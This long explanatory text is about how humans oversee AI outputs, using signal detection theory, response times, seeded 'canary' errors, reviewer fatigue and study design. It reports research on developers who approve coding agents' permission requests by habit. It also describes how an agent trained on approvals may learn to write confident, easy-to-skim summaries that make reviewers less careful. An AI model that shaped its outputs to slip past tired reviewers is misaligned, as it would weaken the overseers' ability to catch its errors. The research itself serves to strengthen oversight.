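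The researchers tested the method by measuring how often a program could identify a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. They took three datasets of real choices and response times, fitted a diffusion model to each participant, and simulated new answers from the fitted models. Using response times reduced mistakes on all three datasets, even when the program wasn't given the non-decision time. But the simulated people followed the diffusion model exactly, so the test shows how much the method could help if real people do too.

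### Learning from pairs that people see once

Computing the ratio requires averages, and a company that trains a reward model may collect only one label per pair. The company could predict each pair's average time from its features, but errors in those predictions would distort the estimated preferences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) cancels most of this distortion by starting from a rough estimate based on choices alone. Suppose the true preference is 0.5, the rough estimate is 0.45, and the predicted time is one second too long. A simple method that compares the choice with the preference multiplied by the predicted time would be off by 0.5. The correction reduces the error to 0.05.

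Combining response times with choices gave more accurate estimates of preferences than choices alone, but all the times were simulated. Even in the test on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of AI-generated images, an existing scoring program and a diffusion model of decision-making generated both the choices and the times.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the formula and uses only the order of the times. If Hana takes 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, training pushes the reward model to score the first pair further apart than the second. The method compares her times only with each other, so it doesn't matter that Ivan is faster. In simulations with labellers of different speeds, it matched a choice-only model while using 61% to 83% of the data. The gain was smallest when a diffusion model generated the data. In that case, accuracy with the full dataset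 rose from 76.3% to 77.7%.

Response times from real labellers didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four labels per pair. When they replaced response time with agreement among the four labellers, the same method scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the choice-only model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match that model's score. So the method can use a good signal of preference strength, but response time wasn't one here. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the labelling form also asked people to rate the strength of their preference, fill in categories and justify their choice, so the recorded time would include much more than choosing.

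### An average of people who disagree

Labellers also differ in what they prefer. Suppose 60% of them mildly prefer answer A, with a drift rate of 0.3, and 40% strongly prefer answer B, with a drift rate of 0.8 towards it. All have a boundary of 6. Together they choose A 52% of the time, although their average drift rate is 0.14 towards B. Response times reflect the difference in strength, since A's supporters average 7.2 seconds and B's average 3.7.

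This average can't be recovered from choices alone, but Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that it can be recovered from choices and response times together, even if every labeller is anonymous and gives a single label. Their method gives quick labels more weight. With a boundary of 6, a label that takes two seconds of decision time counts about 15 times as much as one that takes eight. The method estimates the boundary from the same data, but assumes that all labellers share it.

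They tested it on simulated data and on real response times from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They wanted to estimate how much people care, on average, about the amount relative to the delay. If the two weights are drawn as an arrow, the estimate from choices alone pointed 6 to 7 degrees away from the target on the real data, and the estimate that also used response times pointed about 4 degrees away. The improvement was small, and choosing between two sums of money takes much less reading than comparing two chatbot answers.

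Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simplified language-model architecture can fail to infer a new labeller's preferences from examples of their choices, however many it sees, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

### Long answers, phone calls and hurried labellers

Reading time is probably the biggest obstacle to using response times for text. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to get through two 300-word answers, while the decision itself may add a few seconds. A strong preference between long answers would then look weaker than a mild one between short answers. Echenique and colleagues' method can correct for a non-decision time that is the same for every label, and they suggest treating length as a feature of the pair when that time varies. That may not be enough if people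 stop reading at the first obvious mistake, because their reading time then depends on what they find. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped MultiPref comparisons by length, but response times still didn't help.

Distraction affects the methods differently. If Hana takes a ten-minute phone call during one of 50 labels, her average time rises by 12 seconds and her ratio falls by two thirds. ResponseRank would only move that label to the bottom of her list. The weighting used by Echenique and colleagues would give it almost no weight, but would give far too much to a careless click. A label given after 0.1 seconds of decision time would count about 25 times as much as one given after two seconds. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention can wander, and suggest tracking their eyes to filter out unreliable answers.

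Differences in caution are harder to filter out. Suppose Hana has to hurry in the afternoon and her boundary falls from 6 to 3, while her preferences stay the same. She now picks the first answer only 76.9% of the time, so a choice-only method would conclude that her preference has halved. Her ratio rises from 0.133 to 0.267, so a method based on the ratio would conclude that it has doubled. With enough labels on similar pairs, the two errors cancel:

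v² = 0.5 × ln(P / (1 − P)) × average signed choice / average decision time

This gives 0.4 for both morning and afternoon. Li and colleagues tried an estimator of this kind and found it less consistent than the plain ratio, but each of their simulated people had constant caution, so there were no changes in caution to correct for. A company could also compare times only within one labelling session, which would help if caution changes more between sessions than during them.

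When a method averages over people, each person's caution affects how much their answers count. An impatient labeller answers quickly, and the method of Echenique and colleagues would treat that speed as a sign of strong preference and give the labeller more influence. Even a perfect estimate of preference strength wouldn't show that the preferred answer is correct, since a misleading answer can convince people quickly and firmly. The experiment by Wen and colleagues illustrates this danger.

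### When approvals get faster

Ana's coding agent asks for her permission before it runs certain commands or changes files. In January she took an average of 7.6 seconds per request and approved 95% of requests. By June she was taking about 5.5 seconds and still approving nearly all of them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list this pattern as a warning sign that a reviewer's attention may be fading. They suggest watching for three others: review time that doesn't increase when the agent's work gets more complex, a falling rate of disagreement with the agent, and a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Their position paper doesn't test how well these signs predict missed errors.

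Faster approvals can also be harmless. Ana may have learned where to look, or the agent may be making simpler requests. But she may instead be gathering less evidence or starting out closer to "approve". The table shows what the diffusion model predicts for each explanation. In January her drift rate is 0.4, her boundary is 6 and her starting point is 4, with "approve" at the upper boundary. Her non-decision time is 3 seconds, and 2% of the agent's requests are flawed. Each change is just large enough to save her about two seconds.

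| What changed by June | Live requests approved | Seeded errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (January) | 95% | 80% |
| Practice: non-decision time is 2 seconds shorter | 95% | 80% |
| Easier requests: drift rate on live requests doubles | 98% | 80% |
| Lower caution: boundary of 4, starting point still two thirds of the way up | 91% | 68% |
| Stronger lean: starting point of 5 | 98% | 56% |
| Some of both: boundary of 4.8, starting point of 3.65 | 96% | 61% |

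Easier requests and a stronger lean towards approving produce the same approval rate and almost the same average time. With easier requests, Ana is as good at catching errors as she was in January, but with a stronger lean she misses more than twice as many. Lower caution alone would make her refuse more sound requests, so a manager might notice the approval rate fall. If she also leans a little more towards approving, the rate hardly changes.

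Checking Ana's live decisions would reveal little about her misses. In January she refuses 48 of 1,000 requests, 16 of them flawed and 32 sound. Someone could review those 48 in an afternoon and work out her false alarm rate, but the four flawed requests she approves are hidden among 952 approvals. Seeded errors avoid this problem if they are as difficult in June as in January and there are enough of them to detect a drop.

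If seeded errors show that she is missing more of them, her false alarm rate helps to explain why. It would rise from 3% to 8% if only her caution had fallen, and drop to 1% if she had only become more inclined to approve. If she catches as many errors as before, the company can check whether she is faster on a fixed set of ordinary requests. If she is, the likely explanation is practice, but if she is faster only on live requests, they have probably become easier.

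Mitchell and colleagues call seeded errors "canaries" and suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance. They also warn that people may adapt to whatever is measured. If Ana knew that the company flagged approvals under five seconds, she could leave each request open for six seconds without reading any more of it.

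### What developers report about their approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (people could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said they didn't read anything when they had three hours to deliver something.

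These are self-reports, and people may not notice or admit how little they read. Salerno and colleagues think a third is probably an underestimate. They also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. We can't tell whether 93% is too high without knowing how many of those prompts deserved approval. They cite a more direct test by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

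Average approval time can also mislead when the mix of requests changes. About 77% of the survey's respondents check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. Suppose Ana spends 3 seconds on a request to read a file and 10 seconds on a request to change one. If the share of read requests grows from 50% to 80%, her average falls from 6.5 to 4.4 seconds, even though she spends as long on each type as before. Comparing times within each type of request avoids this problem. Seeded errors should also include routine-looking requests, because a test made up only of alarming deletions would measure Ana when she is most careful.

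Some quick approvals only postpone the review. Just over half of respondents check the result once the agent has finished, and some interviewees pay less attention when the agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. A company that logs only the time spent on the permission prompt misses part of the time these people spend on review, so it would underestimate how carefully they work. However, a later check doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible.

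Salerno and colleagues warn against using past approvals to teach systems which actions to allow automatically, because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar danger in training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, an agent may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even less careful. Adding response times could make this worse. If preference is measured by the ratio of choice to response time, a tired reviewer who approves everything in one second would seem to like the agent's work more than a careful reviewer who approves it after ten.

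## Setting the rejection threshold and the time per item

Seeded errors can show Ana's company how strongly she leans towards approving. Whether she leans too far depends on how common flaws are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The company also needs to know both to decide how long she should spend on each request.

### The best cut-off

Julia checks short replies that an AI system drafts to an online shop's customers. One in twenty is flawed, perhaps because it promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer. She should reject a reply if accepting it would cost more on average. At the best cut-off, the two expected costs are equal:

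share flawed × chance that a flawed reply looks this suspicious × cost of a miss = share sound × chance that a sound reply looks this suspicious × cost of a false alarm

Dividing the first chance by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often flawed replies look this suspicious than sound ones do. Its best value at the cut-off is

ratio = (share sound / share flawed) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

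Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use the same rule and define each cost as a difference between two outcomes. The cost of a miss is how much worse it is to let a flawed reply through than to catch it. If a colleague must spend ten minutes rewriting each reply that is caught, the cost of a miss is a little less than the damage the reply does, because a miss avoids the rewriting.

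When the curves for flawed and sound replies are equally wide, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′, the distance between the curves, times the distance from the halfway point. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln(ratio) / d′

If Julia's d′ is 1.5, her best cut-off varies enormously with the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Best c | Flawed replies rejected | Sound replies rejected |
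|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.96 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 5 | +0.89 | 44% | 5% |
| 19 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 100 | −1.11 | 97% | 64% |

In the top row, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and ln(19) is 2.94. Julia lets through eight flaws in nine and makes about 48 mistakes in 1,000 replies, compared with 50 if she accepted everything unread. No other cut-off would lead to fewer mistakes, so leaning towards accepting is not in itself an error. A shop that is unhappy with an 11% detection rate believes misses are worse than false alarms, and it should tell Julia roughly how much worse.

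Time pressure changes the best criterion too, because it lowers d′. If a time limit halves Julia's d′ to 0.75 and the two mistakes are equally bad, her best c doubles to 3.93 and she should reject almost nothing. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she should reject 97% of sound replies and nearly all flawed ones. The less she can learn from a reply, the more she should rely on the base rate and on how bad each mistake is, so a time limit can justify a stronger bias toward accepting or rejecting.

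The reviewer needs two cut-offs if a program flags suspicious replies before she reads them, one for flagged replies and one for the rest. Douer and Meyer calculate each from the share of flawed replies in its group. Suppose the program flags 80% of flawed replies and 10% of sound ones, and that 30% of flagged replies and 1.2% of the others are therefore flawed. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, her best cut-offs are c = −1.39 for flagged replies and c = +1.00 for the rest. If her errors are unrelated to the program's, she would catch 87% of all flaws instead of 77% and reject 11% of sound replies instead of 23%.

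### What people do when flaws are rare

People become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like baggage X-rays. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that these people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

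Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in real breast cancer screening. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer.

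| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases reported as abnormal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Laboratory session, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The values of d′ and c follow from the published rates. The difference in d′ could be due to chance, but the difference in c is probably too large for that. Working conditions also differed between the clinic and the laboratory, so rarity may not explain the whole change.

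Evans and colleagues think that reluctance to report rare things is sensible in most of life but may not be in cancer screening. Whether it is sensible there depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. The likelihood ratio at the radiologists' cut-off, exp(c × d′), was about 1.2 in the clinic. If 1% of cases are cancers, that cut-off is best when a missed cancer is about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. At the usual rate of 0.3%, it is best when a missed cancer is about 270 times as bad. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is a thousand times as bad should want the radiologists to report more cases.

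The radiologists also adjusted far less than the formula recommends. If the costs stay the same, the likelihood ratio should increase 99-fold when the share of cancers falls from 50% to 1%, but theirs only doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. A reviewer's c in a test where half the outputs are flawed therefore poorly predicts her c in live work, and the formula doesn't accurately convert one into the other.

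*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also found that rarity mainly affects the criterion, using a much larger body of evidence that combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, c was higher by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while d′ did not change reliably. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Time limits did not significantly change the shift, but tasks with tight limits also tended to differ in other ways, such as having fewer items to search.

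The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers strengthens the expectation that the next image will be empty. Most overseers get no such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate how large their shift is.

Some overseers could instead start rejecting more borderline items as bad ones become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As members of a category became rarer, people began to include borderline cases they would previously have left out. This seems more likely when overseers apply a vague standard, such as whether a reply is polite enough, than when they check whether a refund amount is correct.

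### Higher standards or less looking

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010), people's criterion and the time they took to answer that no target was there both changed with the share of images that contained a target. Wolfe and Van Wert conclude that rarity changes both how much evidence people need before calling an item a target and how long they search before giving up.

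It is hard to tell from accept and reject decisions alone whether a reviewer has raised the rejection threshold or spent less time per item. Suppose Julia normally rejects 80% of flawed replies and 4% of sound ones. If she reads only the first half of each reply, and judges that half as she always did, she rejects 40% and 2%. Her c rises from 0.45 to 1.15, so she seems to want more evidence before rejecting, but she has only stopped reading sooner. Her d′ also falls, from 2.6 to 1.8.

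Fleck and Mitroff found a simpler cause in a fast task. Twenty people searched for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no corrections possible | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the people with the extra key had missed about as many tools as the others. They had often noticed the tool just after pressing "absent" out of habit. Answers in this experiment took under three seconds on average, whereas Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Hasty key presses therefore probably don't explain the missed cancers. They could plausibly explain the mistakes of a developer who approves an agent's requests every few seconds, and an undo button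 would be an easy remedy if the agent waits briefly before acting.

### What retraining and seeded errors change

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for this effect, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of images with common targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets. This also increased false alarms, as we would expect if it mainly moved the criterion. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar benefit in a test of airport screeners, who found more weapons in a set of bags with many threats and stayed better at finding them when threats became rare again.

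Seeded errors can have the same effect without a separate training session. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T to every 250 ordinary ones, and showing students the T after they answered, raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays. This worked whether the researchers scattered the extra displays or presented them as part of a block halfway through.

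The benefit depended on which letters the researchers seeded. When people looked for both T and O but all the seeded displays contained the same letter, they became no better at finding the other one. In a later experiment, 80% of seeded displays contained one letter and 20% the other. Hits rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the rarer one, though the second increase could be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain why the benefit depended on the seeded letter. They didn't inspect more items.

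If this applies to Julia, seeding wrong refund amounts would help her catch those errors but do little to help her catch replies that reveal another customer's address. Letters are much simpler than text, though, and people may generalise more when different flaws clearly belong together. Rare types of flaw need particular attention. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

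Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on seeded errors. Feedback on every item worsens the low-prevalence effect by showing people how rare targets are, but feedback on seeded errors alone makes targets seem common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with an alternative, having two people screen each case.

### Dividing a fixed hour

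So far we have treated Julia's d′ as fixed, but it depends on how long she looks at each reply. Suppose she has one hour to review 300 replies, 15 of which are flawed. A miss carries a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 1. Her sensitivity follows the levelling-off speed-accuracy curve, with a ceiling of 2.5, an intercept t₀ of 2 seconds and a k of 10 seconds.

If she spends 12 seconds on each reply, her d′ is 2.5 × (1 − exp(−1)), or 1.58. The best ratio is 19 / 20, so her best c is close to 0. She rejects 79% of flawed replies and 22% of sound ones. The three flaws she misses cost about 62 and the 64 false alarms cost 64, for a total of 126. The table compares this with spending longer on fewer replies and accepting the rest unread. The last column gives the results if t₀ is 10 seconds, perhaps because she has to open the customer's order before she can judge the reply.

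| Plan | Cost if t₀ = 2 s | Cost if t₀ = 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything unread | 300 | 300 |
| Check all 300 for 12 seconds | 126 | 240 |
| Check 180 for 20 seconds | 172 | 195 |
| Check 100 for 36 seconds | 222 | 224 |

The expected loss from an unread reply is 1, because 5% of replies are flawed and each missed flaw is a loss of 20. With the short intercept, a 12-second check reduces the expected loss by 0.58 and a 36-second check reduces it by 0.78, so three quick checks save much more than one thorough check. With the long intercept, only two of the 12 seconds are useful to Julia. A quick check saves 0.20, so three save 0.60, less than the 0.76 from one thorough check. The best time is in between, at about 20 seconds per reply.

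These results assume that all replies are equally difficult, that Julia doesn't tire, that she always uses the best cut-off, and that she picks the replies to check at random. The last assumption matters most. If a program could put 12 of the 15 flawed replies among the 100 she checks for 36 seconds each, the cost with the short intercept would fall from 222 to about 91, well below the 126 for checking everything.

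The shop also chooses whether to accept or reject unread replies. Rejecting all 300 would cost 285, slightly less than accepting them all, because the cost of a miss is so high here. But a shop that rejected every reply would get no use out of the AI system, and someone would have to rewrite all the replies, which would probably raise the cost of a false alarm above 1.

If Julia leans towards accepting, with a c of +0.5, the cost of checking every reply for 12 seconds is 144 instead of 126. With a c of +1, it is 185. Seeding 50 errors an hour, about as densely as Becker and colleagues did, would leave her only 10.3 seconds per reply. Even if this removed her lean, the cost would be about 141, so seeding at that rate is hardly worthwhile for the milder lean but clearly worthwhile for the stronger one. A handful of seeded errors would take much less of her time but might not change how common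 flaws seem to her.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the general constraint as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each output needs for a review of the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Julia can review 300 replies in her hour at 12 seconds each, or 100 at 36 seconds each. The 30,000 requests at the court in Los Angeles take 2,000 hours a year at four minutes each, and would take about 7,000 hours at the 14.1 minutes that trained law students needed.

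An organisation that exceeds the limit has to skip outputs or review them less thoroughly. If the AI system starts producing 600 replies an hour and Julia still checks them all, she has six seconds for each, and the cost rises from 126 to about 398. She misses between nine and ten flaws an hour instead of three, but she also catches 20 instead of 12 because there are twice as many to find. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and a shop that counts only the flaws Julia catches would think its review had improved.

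Hiring provides only temporary relief if the volume of work keeps growing by a fixed percentage. In Naito's model, if work grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise constant capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work people can submit for review. The model is a hypothesis that nobody has calibrated against real institutions, but submissions can surge. Naito cites 82,188 patent applications in Japan in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, an increase the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

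### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence on cutting review time in real work also comes from patents. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied more than a million applications that the US Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, but each step up the pay scale cuts the time they are allowed by roughly 10% to 15%, which can add up to a cut of about half over a career.

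Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners from one promotion to the next, so differences between strict and lenient examiners can't explain the results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners shouldn't get better ones. Some promotions and pay rises leave the time allowance unchanged, and examiners reach those that change it after different numbers of years. This helps separate the effect of the time allowance from the effects of status and experience.

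With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long. As their time fell by half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman also found that inventors who obtained a US patent after these promotions were less likely to obtain one from the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

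Hurried examiners erred towards granting because the law treats an application as valid unless the examiner can state a reason to reject it, so running out of time leads to a grant. The same rule would make Elena, the caption checker, miss more flawed captions. If the newspaper gave her ten seconds per caption and published the roughly 17% she was still undecided about, she would stop only 76% of flawed captions instead of 92%, while the share of sound captions she rejected would barely fall, from 8% to 7%.

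When examiners lower their standard, they start granting applications that would only just have failed before, and these are worse than the average patent even if d′ stays the same. The lower quality of the extra patents therefore doesn't show that examiners became worse at telling good applications from bad. The drop in searching is better evidence that they also had less information. Frakes and Wasserman had no record of which individual applications should have been granted, so nobody can calculate from their data how much of the change was leniency and how much was lost sensitivity.

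## Designing and reporting judgment time in an oversight study

An organisation running its own study can avoid the problem Frakes and Wasserman faced by using outputs with known answers, but it also has to control and record time. Suppose the pension fund where Clara and David work wants to know whether it can safely limit reviewers to one minute per letter.

### Decisions to make before the test

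The fund should start by defining the signal. If it wants to know whether reviewers catch the AI system's mistakes, the signal is a letter that shouldn't go out, and people other than the reviewers have to identify those letters. Two of them could check each letter independently against the member's file, and a third could settle disagreements. The fund should also store the exact text that each reviewer sees. If the system rewrites letters on request, a reviewer may accept a corrected version of a flawed draft, and if the fund had logged only the original draft, it would count that as a miss.

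The fund next has to choose the share of flawed letters. When the hit and false alarm rates are about equally far from 50%, an even split gives the most precise d′ for a given number of letters, but reviewers may then use a different criterion than they do in live work. The fund should keep the share the same under every time limit and tell all reviewers the same thing about it. Otherwise a change in c could come from the share of flaws rather than the time limit.

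The fund then needs at least three time conditions, such as one minute, three minutes and no limit. With only two, it could measure how much the one-minute limit reduces reviewers' performance, but not whether a slightly longer limit would recover most of the loss. The untimed condition shows how well reviewers can do on these letters when they have as much time as they want.

A pilot for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) illustrates why the untimed condition matters. The study tested a simple form of *debate*, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them, although here people wrote the arguments. Judges answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and their accuracy was similar under limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. At 240 words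 a minute, reading a whole story takes about 21 minutes, so even the longest limit allowed time for only a tenth of it. Without an untimed condition, we can't tell whether accuracy had levelled off or had hardly begun to rise.

If the same reviewers work under every time limit, the fund should schedule the limits on different days and randomise their order, because habits formed under pressure can carry over. Reviewers also need practice beforehand. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave human judges five weeks of practice, then withheld feedback during the test to reduce learning effects.

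If reviewers will have an AI assistant, the fund should collect judgments both with and without it, under the same time limits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) shows how much AI assistance can change accuracy. People chose between two statements about a scientific topic, before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, people questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

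The advantage of debate is 9 percentage points when comparing only the final answers and 19 when comparing the changes. The second figure may be too high, because a group that starts at 41% on a choice between two answers would reach 50% by guessing at random, which is about half of the gain. A group that answered twice and spent the time in between thinking, without a debate to read, would show how much the debate itself contributed.

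The platform should log when each letter appears and when the reviewer opens each attached document, leaves the window, returns to it, chooses an answer and submits it. An analyst can then separate reading from interruptions.

Finally, the fund should write and date its analysis plan before the test, ideally in a public registry. The plan should specify the main comparison, the number of letters, how unfinished answers will be treated, the rule for excluding very fast or slow answers, and the correction for rates of 0 and 1.

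### How many flawed outputs a study needs

The standard error of d′ is approximately the square root of

H(1 − H) / (n₁ × h₁²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ × h₂²)

Here n₁ is the number of flawed outputs and n₂ the number of sound ones. The heights of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(F) are h₁ and h₂. (Excel gives them as NORM.S.DIST(z, FALSE), and R as dnorm.)

Clara's untimed hit rate is 0.8 and her false alarm rate is 0.2, so both heights are 0.28. With 20 flawed and 20 sound letters, each term is 0.16 / (20 × 0.0784), or 0.102. They add up to 0.204, and the square root is 0.45.

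| Flawed outputs | Sound outputs | Standard error of d′ | 95% interval around 1.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.34 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.14 | 1.4 to 2.0 |

The second and third rows both use 200 letters, but the third gives a much more precise estimate. With only 20 flawed letters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.32, however many sound letters the study includes. If flaws are as rare in a study as in live work, reviewers therefore spend most of their time on letters that add little precision.

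Comparing two time limits takes more data because both estimates contain error. The next table shows how many flawed outputs each time limit needs, plus an equal number of sound ones, for an 80% chance of detecting a loss at the 5% significance level. The losses are those of Ben, David and Clara from earlier sections.

| Change in d′ | Flawed outputs needed per time limit |
|---|---|
| 1.68 to 0.84 (Ben) | 85 |
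| 1.68 to 1.35 (David) | 550 |
| 1.68 to 1.53 (Clara) | 3,100 |

Few organisations could ask one person to judge 550 flawed letters under each limit. Most will have to combine data from many reviewers.

### What pooling can and cannot rescue

If 30 reviewers each judge 20 flawed and 20 sound letters under each time limit, the fund has 600 judgments of flawed letters per limit. A hierarchical model can then estimate the average loss with a standard error of about 0.11, which is small enough to detect a loss like David's. The standard error is a little larger if the limit affects some reviewers more than others.

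A hierarchical model also avoids underestimating sensitivity, which can happen when answers are pooled across reviewers with different criteria. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2.0, but one has a c of +1 and the other a c of −1. The first rejects 50% of flawed letters and 2% of sound ones, and the second rejects 98% and 50%. Their pooled rejection rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. If a time limit made reviewers' criteria more varied, pooling would make them look less sensitive even if their d′ had not changed.

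Pooling won't show which reviewers are good at the job, because it pulls each reviewer's score towards the average. It also can't make up for testing reviewers on only a few flaws. The fund would learn more by having three reviewers judge each of 200 flawed letters than by giving all 30 reviewers the same 20.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people checked an AI's answers to questions outside their expertise. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

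In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with the AI. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the AI would have given them 75%. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers, which made no significant difference to overall accuracy. These people did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but that finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs a new test.

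Each of the 192 participants had exactly one question that the AI had answered wrongly, and 72 of them got it right, so the hit rate H for the AI's errors is 0.375. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers, so d′ is about 0.6 and c is about +0.6.

Even that d′ may be too high. Recchia and colleagues recorded the AI's answers before the experiment, and in 20 of the 72 conversations the AI supported the right answer when the participant asked. Those 20 participants are counted as hits, but they may just have agreed with the AI.

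The second study gave people more time: 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They gave a probability for each answer at the start, again after reading the AI's answer, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of AI-generated questions to look into. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, not a significant difference.

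After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. In the diffusion model, research like this would correspond to a drift towards the wrong answer, so extra time would reduce accuracy. If we measure time in minutes, someone who starts neutral with a drift rate of −0.1 is right 42% of the time after four minutes and 31% after 25.

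Another possible explanation is that questions that mislead an AI also have misleading search results, which would lead people towards the wrong answer even if they hadn't seen the AI's. Ten other people did the research without any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Testing a larger group without AI answers, and scoring them separately on the questions the AI got wrong, could help decide between the explanations.

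An accuracy of 74% says little about oversight when the AI is right 75% of the time:

| Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 74% | 0 |
| 26% | 10% | 74% | 0.6 |
| 56% | 20% | 74% | 1.0 |

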